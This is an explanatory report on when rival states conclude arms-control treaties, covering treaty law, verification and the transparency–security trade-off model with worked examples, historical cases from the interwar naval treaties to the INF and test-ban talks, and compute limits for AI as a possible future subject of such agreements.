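# When arms-control treaties form, and what commercial advantage does to them

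## What is an arms-control treaty, and what has to happen before one exists?

An arms-control treaty is a written agreement in which states accept a restriction on making, holding, testing, deploying or using a weapon. The parties are usually rivals or potential rivals, since a state has little reason to bargain over the arsenal of a country it does not fear. Such agreements are uncommon. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Vaynman traces them back to 1713 and counts about 225 since then, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on a defeated enemy, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so rivals have freely agreed to fewer than 225.

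Scholars disagree about why a few arms competitions led to agreements and many others did not. The question has new practical importance because some people now propose that states limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), a technology with both military and commercial value.

### Arms control, disarmament and the kinds of limit

The usual starting point is the definition that the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in 1961, which *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) quotes in full. It covers all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. That includes even an emergency telephone line between two capitals, which restricts nobody's weapons. This report uses a narrower definition that requires an agreed restriction.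 It is close to Gallagher's in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, which includes any cooperative constraint on the security-related capabilities or behaviour of sovereign states.

Disarmament means getting rid of one kind of weapon or all weapons. Arms control limits weapons but can leave large arsenals in place, so a disarmament treaty is an arms-control treaty with the limit set at zero. In the first decade after 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed "general and complete disarmament" without reaching agreement. Gallagher traces the more modest idea of arms control to the early 1950s, when a State Department advisory committee under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended limiting the number and type of nuclear weapons to levels low enough that neither side need fear a sudden knock-out blow.

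Limits also differ in the act they restrict. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but lets its parties make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids possession. New START capped the number of long-range nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia could each deploy. It expired in February 2026, and the president of the UN General Assembly noted that strategic arsenals were without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The main treaty on testing is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, in which each party undertakes not to carry out any nuclear explosion, according to the text reproduced in NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids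 its nuclear-armed members to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone else.

The act a treaty bans determines what a rival has to watch for. A ban on possessing gas shells is much harder to check than a ban on using them, because a gas attack leaves casualties whom the other side can examine and show to the world, while a stock of shells in a warehouse leaves no such trace.

### From proposal to binding law

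The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or a "convention" can be just as binding as an agreement called a "treaty". Governments also make political commitments, which they do not intend to be legally binding. These can restrain weapons too, but the steps below do not apply to them.

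One or more governments propose a treaty. If others take up the proposal, representatives negotiate a text, sometimes for many years, and then adopt it, which fixes the wording. Adoption needs the consent of every state that helped draft the text or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote, unless two-thirds vote to use a different rule.

The next step is signature. Where a treaty requires ratification, as major arms-control treaties normally do, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's terms. The state must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. It finally consents to the treaty by ratifying it. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty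 calls for. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve, so a minority of more than a third can block a treaty that the president has signed.

A state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for itself, if the treaty allows it and the reservation does not contradict the treaty's purpose. Many parties to the Geneva Protocol reserved the right to respond to a gas attack with gas, which made the ban on use closer to a ban on first use.

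Even a state that has ratified a treaty is not bound by it until the treaty enters into force. The text normally sets the condition for entry into force, which may be a date, a number of ratifications, or ratification by particular states. If the text sets no condition, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every negotiating state. Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and states that never signed it can often join by accession.

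Two nuclear treaties show how a text can get through most of these steps without binding the important states. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Thirty years later, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*), but it is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 listed states, chosen because they had nuclear technology when the treaty was being negotiated, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not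 signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. These nine include seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. The ratification requirement protects each state from being bound while a rival stays free, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, by contrast, did not need any particular country's consent to take effect. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 75 parties. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* summarises it as banning nearly everything a state might do with a nuclear weapon, from development and possession to transfer and the threat of use. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference in late 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, and under the Vienna Convention a treaty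 creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Finding out when rivals limit a weapon therefore requires checking whether the states that hold it, or could soon build it, have accepted the limit, rather than just counting signatures or treaties in force.

States also sometimes limit their weapons activity without a binding treaty. When the UN Secretary-General called for ratification of the test ban in August 2026, he also urged the nuclear powers to keep up their pauses in testing, which any of them can end at will.

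### Why both sides can gain and still fear each other

Rivals may have good reason to want a limit. Egel and Vaynman list the possible benefits as lower spending on an arms race, a smaller risk that a conflict starts or escalates, and less damage if war happens anyway. For example, if two states each build a hundred missiles, both have spent money without either gaining on the other.

The difficulty is that each state would like to carry on while the other stops. The two-by-two table ranks the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

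| | **State B holds back** | **State B arms** |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A: 3, B: 3. Both save the cost, and neither gains an advantage. | A: 1, B: 4. B gains the advantage, and A is exposed. |
| **State A arms** | A: 4, B: 1. A gains the advantage, and B is exposed. | A: 2, B: 2. Both pay, and neither gains an advantage. |

A does better by arming whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or arms (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both arm and end with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

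Because states deal with each other repeatedly, much depends on how quickly each can discover what the other is doing. If B breaks an agreement and A finds out within a month, B has an advantage for that month, then A arms too and both are back at 2. If B can hide the breach for ten years, cheating is far more attractive and A has more to fear from signing. Vaynman points out that states can often develop new military capabilities in secret, and that a state which wrongly expects restraint, and so fails to match a threat, may lose more than it would have spent on weapons.

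The ranking in the table is open to dispute. A government that expects to win an arms race may prefer the race to mutual restraint, in which case no agreement is possible. According to Gallagher, officials in the Reagan administration thought the United States needed superior forces to deter the Soviet Union, whereas Schelling and Halperin had thought both superpowers shared an overriding interest in avoiding nuclear war. Some scholars go further and argue that states will always seek security through advantage or strong defences, so arms control merely records what powerful states already wanted. Vaynman sets that argument aside and assumes that states can gain from cooperation. The table rests on the same assumption, which may be wrong for any particular weapon.

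### How a state finds out whether its rival complies

Monitoring means gathering information about what the other side does, through intelligence, declarations or inspections. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping the agreement. A government is monitoring when it photographs a new missile silo by satellite, and verifying when it decides whether the silo breaks a treaty. Many writers don't separate the two. *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024), for example, uses "verification" for the practical measures by which treaty partners check each other's compliance. The distinction matters because two governments can look at the same photograph and disagree about what it proves.

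National technical means are the satellites and other tools a state uses to monitor another without its cooperation. Egel and Vaynman recount that these tools allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to do without inspections in some of the agreements they made from the 1970s on. They work well for large objects in the open, such as silos and submarines in port, but are much less useful for monitoring activity indoors. For that, a treaty needs declarations, on-site inspectors or a third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear activity. Treaties vary widely in how they handle verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions, while the United Nations Secretary-General, in the foreword to an expert report on verification, described the Chemical Weapons Convention's arrangements as the most far-reaching ever made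 for a disarmament agreement.

Negotiators have long disagreed about how much checking is enough. In the first nuclear decade, the United States wanted proof that intrusive inspections would work before it accepted any controls. Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues proposed a lower standard. As Gallagher describes it, monitoring is "adequate" if it can deter or reveal a militarily significant violation in time to prevent harm to national security. Monitoring could meet that standard even if it missed a few illegal rifles, but might not if it missed a few hidden nuclear warheads.

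Inspections can harm the security of even an honest state, because access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. This is called the transparency–security trade-off. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn what else is there, or how to attack it. George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, told colleagues in 1988 that they would have to weigh how intrusive the inspections they demanded were against the effect on their own security. Good verification arrangements can still be worthwhile. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that they give parties confidence that giving up a weapon will improve their security rather than damage it, and that they cost little compared with armed forces and war.

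Compliance is also harder to check when a technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both military and civilian uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with more work, enrich it for bombs. An inspector who finds an enrichment plant, unlike one who finds a missile, therefore still has to establish what its owner is doing with it. As early as 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal Committee, which advised the American government, argued that only an international agency could manage such a technology.

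### Computing power as something to limit

Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. During training, the chips process a large body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the system's internal numbers to improve its output. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days if they ran at full speed throughout. A compute limit would be an agreed ceiling on the FLOP used to train a system, or on the number of chips that may be used together. Compute limits attract attention because a finished AI system is essentially a file, which anyone who holds it can copy and send abroad, whereas chips are physical objects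 that an inspector could in principle count. Chips are also dual-use, since an army and an online shop can use the same kind.

### Four candidate conditions

The record gives little support to the idea that some limits come about because the parties are on friendly terms. The Soviet Union and the United States concluded their 1972 agreement on strategic weapons during a thaw, but, as Egel and Vaynman observe, they negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles amid tension. Vaynman instead points to domestic political upheaval, which makes a rival's intentions harder to read and so can make a closely monitored agreement worth the risk. That may help explain the timing of some treaties, but it explains less about why states limit one weapon and not another.

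Four other conditions bear more directly on that question, and there is a plausible argument for each. The first is a shock, either a catastrophe or a near-miss such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A shock might persuade leaders that continuing is riskier than they had thought. The second is the stakes, meaning what a state would lose by accepting a limit, including the weapons it holds or wants, the missions they serve and the industry behind them. States might readily agree to give up what they hardly value. The third is verifiability, for the reasons that the table and the trade-off above suggest.

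The last is commercial advantage, the income, growth or market position that a state or its companies gain from a technology that a treaty would restrict. It overlaps with the stakes, since arms manufacturers also have profits to lose. But while a limit on a missile mostly affects armed forces and their suppliers, a limit on a profitable civilian technology also affects firms, workers and customers unconnected to weapons. Their opposition might prevent a treaty, or the prospect of trade might give negotiators something to offer in return for restraint.

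## Why do rivals that would both gain from a limit so rarely agree on one?

One explanation, based on the prisoner's dilemma, is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this is incomplete because a state that intends to comply can prove it by allowing its rival to inspect. With enough access, the rival would discover any cheating at once and respond, so neither side would have to trust the other. A limit would also save both sides money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of everything it produced. It remains to be explained why states refuse each other the access that a limit requires.

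Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree on limits because inspectors may learn more than whether a state is complying, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. They use a mathematical model to show when this problem rules out a deal.

### The model

Two states bargain over something both want, such as territory or influence, worth a total of 1 per period. State A monitors state B, which may arm. Each period, A offers B a share, and if B accepts, it then decides whether to try to arm. A can instead invade, bomb, impose sanctions or build up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these as "conflict" because each is a costly way for A to preserve its power relative to B.

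The model uses these quantities:

- k is what one attempt at arming costs B.
- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period. Success becomes known immediately and lets B demand a larger share.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt.
- δ, the discount factor, is what a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain now.
- W is B's value from conflict once it has armed, and V is B's value if the deal collapses.
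- S is the surplus, the total value available minus what A and B would get between them without a deal.

Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives B a larger share than it otherwise would. If A catches B trying to arm, the deal ends. Such a deal can work without inspections only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. With probability λ, B becomes armed and gains W − V in the next period, and the attempt costs k. The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. The most A can offer B for complying is the whole surplus, because A would do better without the deal if it gave away more. B loses this reward if it succeeds in arming, which ends the deal, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. If B fails undetected, it keeps the reward and can try again.

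The condition sets a minimum for τ, and Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher if B could arm quickly or if B's new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power. A limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads shift the balance less when a state already has a hundred.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. Let δ = 0.9, so that 1 per period for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Without a deal, an arms race leaves A with 7 and B with 2 and destroys the remaining 1, so S = 1. B would get 5 from conflict once armed. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by k = 0.1 and succeeds with probability λ = 0.2. A would not tolerate these attempts, because doing so would leave it with only about 6.8, less than the 7 it gets from the arms race.

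In the deal most generous to B, A keeps 7 and B gets 3. If B complies, that 3 is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 after discounting. The table shows what B can expect if it cheats instead, for two values of τ.

| Result of B's attempt | Value to B | Chance if τ = 0.25 | Chance if τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeds | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| It fails and A detects it | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| It fails and A notices nothing | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
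| **Expected value, discounted, minus k** | | **2.78** | **2.60** |

B does better by cheating when A detects a quarter of attempts (2.78 versus 2.7), but not when A detects half. With these numbers, the condition is 0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.44, so τ, the share of attempts A detects, must be at least about 0.36. A can therefore deter B even if it misses most attempts in any one period.

### How much inspectors may learn

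Suppose that A's satellites and spies detect only a quarter of attempts. A deal then needs inspections, and those may also show A where B's forces are weak. Let W_A be A's value from conflict while B is open to inspection. A deal with inspections has to meet a further condition:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the total value available, here 10, which must be large enough for each state to get at least what it could by openly breaking the deal. A could use what the inspectors had learned to attack or to build up its own forces. B could throw the inspectors out and then arm, which in the example is worth about 2.5 to it. Any deal must leave B that much, so A can get at most about 7.5. If inspections raise A's value from conflict above 7.5, A would rather exploit the information than keep any deal B would accept. B can foresee this, so it refuses to admit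 the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this constraint the security requirement.

The two requirements also affect each other. Once W_A rises above 7, A needs more from the deal, which leaves less to reward B for complying, so τ must exceed 0.36. If B loses exactly what A gains from the information, the minimum τ is about 0.49 when W_A is 7.5. Inspections good enough at catching cheats to raise τ to 0.6 would therefore allow a deal if they raised W_A to 7.2, but not if they raised it to 7.8.

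Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however much B wanted to arm. Their proof depends on the assumption that a single attempt to arm has only a small chance of success before A can respond. If W in the example were 8 instead of 5, B would gain from cheating even if A detected every attempt, because a one-in-five chance of winning the larger prize would be worth the punishment.

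The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to the case where both states can arm and monitor. The results are similar, and a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what else inspectors would find at the sites they need to visit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a small number of large plants. To check the weapons ban, they might have to search many military bases for a small activity that a state could pass off as testing conventional explosives. This helps explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

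Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that states will accept more monitoring if they can be sure that the instrument collects only the agreed information. A third party might provide that assurance, but a state may suspect that its rival has infiltrated the third party, as happened in Iraq.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. If Iraq had proved that it was disarmed, and the United States had in return lifted the sanctions and not invaded, both would have avoided enormous losses.

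American intelligence could not determine on its own whether Iraq was still seeking nuclear and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect. When American agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still seeking such weapons, they were relying almost entirely on presumption. They knew Iraq was good at hiding its programmes, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

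Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have put Saddam in danger, because the United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal protection. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspectors' request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

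The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman's claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off is less certain. Some scholars doubt that any inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost, but that group searched the country after the invasion, under military occupation. A government already trying to overthrow Saddam might also have continued after he proved he was disarmed.

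### Why the interwar powers limited only warships

Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on armies, air forces and navies but agreed only on naval ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. The treaty also capped the size of each ship and the calibre of its guns. This treaty and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned the limits. Coe and Vaynman report that the powers spent less on such ships for over a decade but kept arming in other ways. They do not estimate the saving.

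Neither treaty needed inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it long before it was ready. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. It expected spies to miss small excesses in tonnage but not large ones.

Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because a state could quickly call up reservists and switch its aircraft factories to military production. Inspections could have dealt with this. The victors of the First World War had closely supervised Germany's disarmament, and even France, which tended to be strict with Germany, accepted that the supervision had worked. But Britain did not want inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while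 other countries did not know. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack, and its ministers feared that inspections would show France how little the promise was worth. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in conference transcripts and internal British and American records for another possible explanation, that states were trying to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on most as defensive. The interwar case is the clearest of the three, because the same governments in the same period limited weapons they could count from outside and failed to limit those they could not. But it does not fully separate the effect of monitoring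 difficulty from that of civilian value, since reservists and aircraft factories also had peacetime uses.

### The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

Both superpowers recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. Most later agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself, such as the missile launchers limited by SALT I in 1972. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles in that class, was an exception.

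These missiles were fairly small and travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night to evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the United States would use them to study Soviet weapons. Coe and Vaynman explain that it had particular reason to worry because it built the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same plant as the SS-25, which the treaty would allow. The two looked alike from outside, so inspectors who examined every missile leaving the plant would also learn about the SS-25.

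American officials came to realise that their proposal also endangered the United States, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. Some nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA favoured dropping on-site inspections altogether.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed continuous monitoring at a single production plant. American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the plant's exit that could check the dimensions of a missile's second stage through its closed canister. The SS-20 and SS-25 had identical first stages but different second stages, so the sensor could identify a banned missile while revealing little about a permitted one.

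Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the risks of inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that these would reveal how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political members outvoted him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that Soviet resistance to inspections had mainly been an attempt to hide such weaknesses. By April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing highly intrusive checks, and at one point the Soviet position went further than the United States would accept.

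Compliance was still first on the list of unresolved issues that advisers brought to President Reagan in September 1987, according to Vaynman. The treaty signed that December allowed several kinds of inspection, some at short notice, but not access anywhere at any time. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

The sensor's history supports Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the sensor reduced what inspections would reveal and an agreement followed. The Soviet change of mind is harder to interpret, because Gorbachev had come to power after the first round failed, and leaders who wanted a treaty for other reasons may have found it easier to decide that inspections were safe. But the Soviet Union does not seem to have rejected inspections on principle. Coe and Vaynman point out that it accepted them in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they posed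 no threat to its other military capabilities.

### What the 40% figure measures

Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings account for "almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries", measured as a share of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending. The figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused, or how much agreements could have saved. Some of the spending would have continued under any realistic treaty, and other obstacles may have prevented a treaty anyway.

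The figure also doesn't measure how often the trade-off blocks agreements in general, because Coe and Vaynman chose the settings to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state, not at random. They make the more modest claim that a severe trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial portion of failures, since one sometimes arose in all three settings.

### Domestic opponents and "adequate" verification

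Gallagher puts more weight on politics. No instrument can determine how much risk of undetected cheating a government should accept, so opponents of a treaty can demand a standard of verification that no acceptable treaty would meet. They may make technical claims that nobody can disprove, or insist on terms the other side is bound to reject.

The early talks on banning nuclear tests show how much room there is for such tactics. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, not scientific findings. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban also warned that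 a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) found two reasons why negotiators failed to agree on verification. One, similar to the trade-off, is that the superpowers used adversarial forms of verification, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy. The other is that opponents of significant arms control made the problem worse in order to block it. During the Reagan presidency, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly warned that official records make verification look like by far the biggest obstacle to arms control, when it may sometimes have been an excuse.

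Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have this power only because the trade-off exists. If inspections were harmless, both states could accept whatever level the most suspicious faction demanded. This is a good reply if that faction would support a treaty once its demands were met, but some opponents would not. Gallagher's dissertation ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a comprehensive test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Coe and Vaynman themselves note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and that the refusal would give the United States the moral high ground.

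The INF talks are evidence to the contrary. Many in the Reagan administration were sceptical of arms control, but once the Soviet Union took intrusive inspections seriously, the administration reduced its inspection demands to protect American secrets and signed the treaty.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other, as Daley argues. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

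### The pursuit of advantage

The historian John Maurer emphasises that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead. If each side wants an advantage, no limit may suit both. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, and that a treaty can preserve an unequal balance. The Washington treaty did so when Japan accepted three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States.

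That answer depends on the two sides having similar expectations about an arms race. The model assumes they do by making the value each state would get from conflict common knowledge, but real governments may both be optimistic. If, in the example, A expected 7.8 from a race and B expected 2.5, their expectations would total 10.3 when only 10 was available. No division could satisfy both, and better monitoring would not help.

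### Refusing to negotiate

Rivals may not get as far as arguing about inspections. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders in the United States, Russia and China have not considered the consequences of failing to agree serious enough to worry about. They also have reason not to look too eager, because a rival might then demand political concessions in return for arms control. Russian officials, for example, might want to keep arms control as a bargaining chip in negotiations over Ukraine.

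In Coe and Vaynman's model, A can make an offer without weakening its position, so this obstacle does not arise. We also cannot judge from their evidence how important the obstacle is, because they study states that did negotiate. The trade-off alone does not easily explain why New START expired without a replacement, since the United States and Russia had let each other's inspectors into their nuclear bases for years. The war in Ukraine may have made such visits seem riskier, but the two governments already knew how to carry them out.

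Complacency about the costs of competition also makes verification harder. If A in the example expected an arms race to leave it with 7.5 instead of 7, the surplus would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the minimum τ would rise from 0.36 to about 0.97. A would be willing to give up less for a deal, and with so little to offer B, it would need almost perfect monitoring to deter cheating. Weisiger thinks a nuclear crisis is the obvious event that could make leaders take the costs more seriously, although he doubts that every crisis would.

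## Do near-misses lead to treaties?

Weisiger's suggestion that a nuclear crisis could make leaders take the costs of competition seriously has one famous precedent. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in a partly secret deal. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison 2022) reports that Kennedy privately put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Nine months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

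The sequence suggests that the near-miss produced the treaty. But the negotiations were already four years old when the crisis began.

### From Cuba to the test ban

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the talks back to October 1958. Radioactive fallout from open-air tests had alarmed people around the world, and both superpowers hoped that a ban would stop other countries from building the bomb. In 1959 and again in 1961, the United States offered a limited ban that would still have allowed underground tests, but the Soviet Union held out for a ban on all tests. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered a full draft of a limited treaty.

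The two leaders were also getting closer in their private letters. Khrushchev wrote on 28 September 1962 that he would accept a limited ban if both sides also stopped underground tests for five years. Kennedy refused the five-year pause because he did not want to send the Senate a treaty that would lapse if the talks on underground tests failed. But he wrote in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the two sides were "within striking distance" of a limited ban, and he proposed finishing it by 1 January 1963.

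After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted to move faster. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy wrote to him that "as we step back from danger" they might make real progress on disarmament. He gave priority to a test ban and to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. At the end of the year, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962) called for energetic efforts to solve the problems that could cause new crises.

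Both sides matched these words with some concessions. The Soviet Union had refused all inspections since late 1961, but in December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three a year. The United States reduced the number it demanded. These concessions were aimed at a complete ban, however, and the talks on that ban failed.

The deadlock ended only in the summer of 1963. In a speech at American University in June, Kennedy called for a new effort and said the United States would not resume atmospheric tests unless others did. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a treaty ten days later. They finished quickly because the Soviet side accepted the Western draft of August 1962 with only two objections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The United States dropped a clause allowing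 peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a clause allowing withdrawal.

Khrushchev's main concession between September 1962 and July 1963 was to drop his demand for a pause in underground testing. The memory of Cuba may explain this, but so may his quarrel with China, which became much worse during the same months. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing, which was determined to test a bomb of its own. This would fit the broader argument in *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

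The crisis had a more direct effect on the hotline, a communications link that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. Allison reports that messages had taken 11 hours to get through during the crisis, a dangerous delay when each side was trying to judge whether the other was about to attack. Schelling and others had already suggested such a link, but the crisis showed why it was needed. However, the hotline did not restrict any weapons. The test ban dealt with fallout and the spread of the bomb, which had worried governments for years, and would not have prevented the shipment of missiles to Cuba.

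### Why underground tests stayed legal

In 1958 an international conference of experts estimated that 170 monitoring posts would detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The posts would also pick up many tremors that could be either tests or earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit some of the sites.

In the early 1960s the United States usually proposed 20 inspection visits a year. Burr and Montford explain that this would have covered 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. The table shows what different quotas could achieve if inspectors chose at random among a hundred tremors, some of which were secret tests.

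| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a state that holds one secret test | Chance of catching a state that holds ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better, because they could have used intelligence to pick the most suspicious tremors. Still, the difference between three and seven inspections mattered if the aim was to deter a long series of secret tests. Neither number would have been much use against a single test, unless a small risk of exposure was enough to deter a government.

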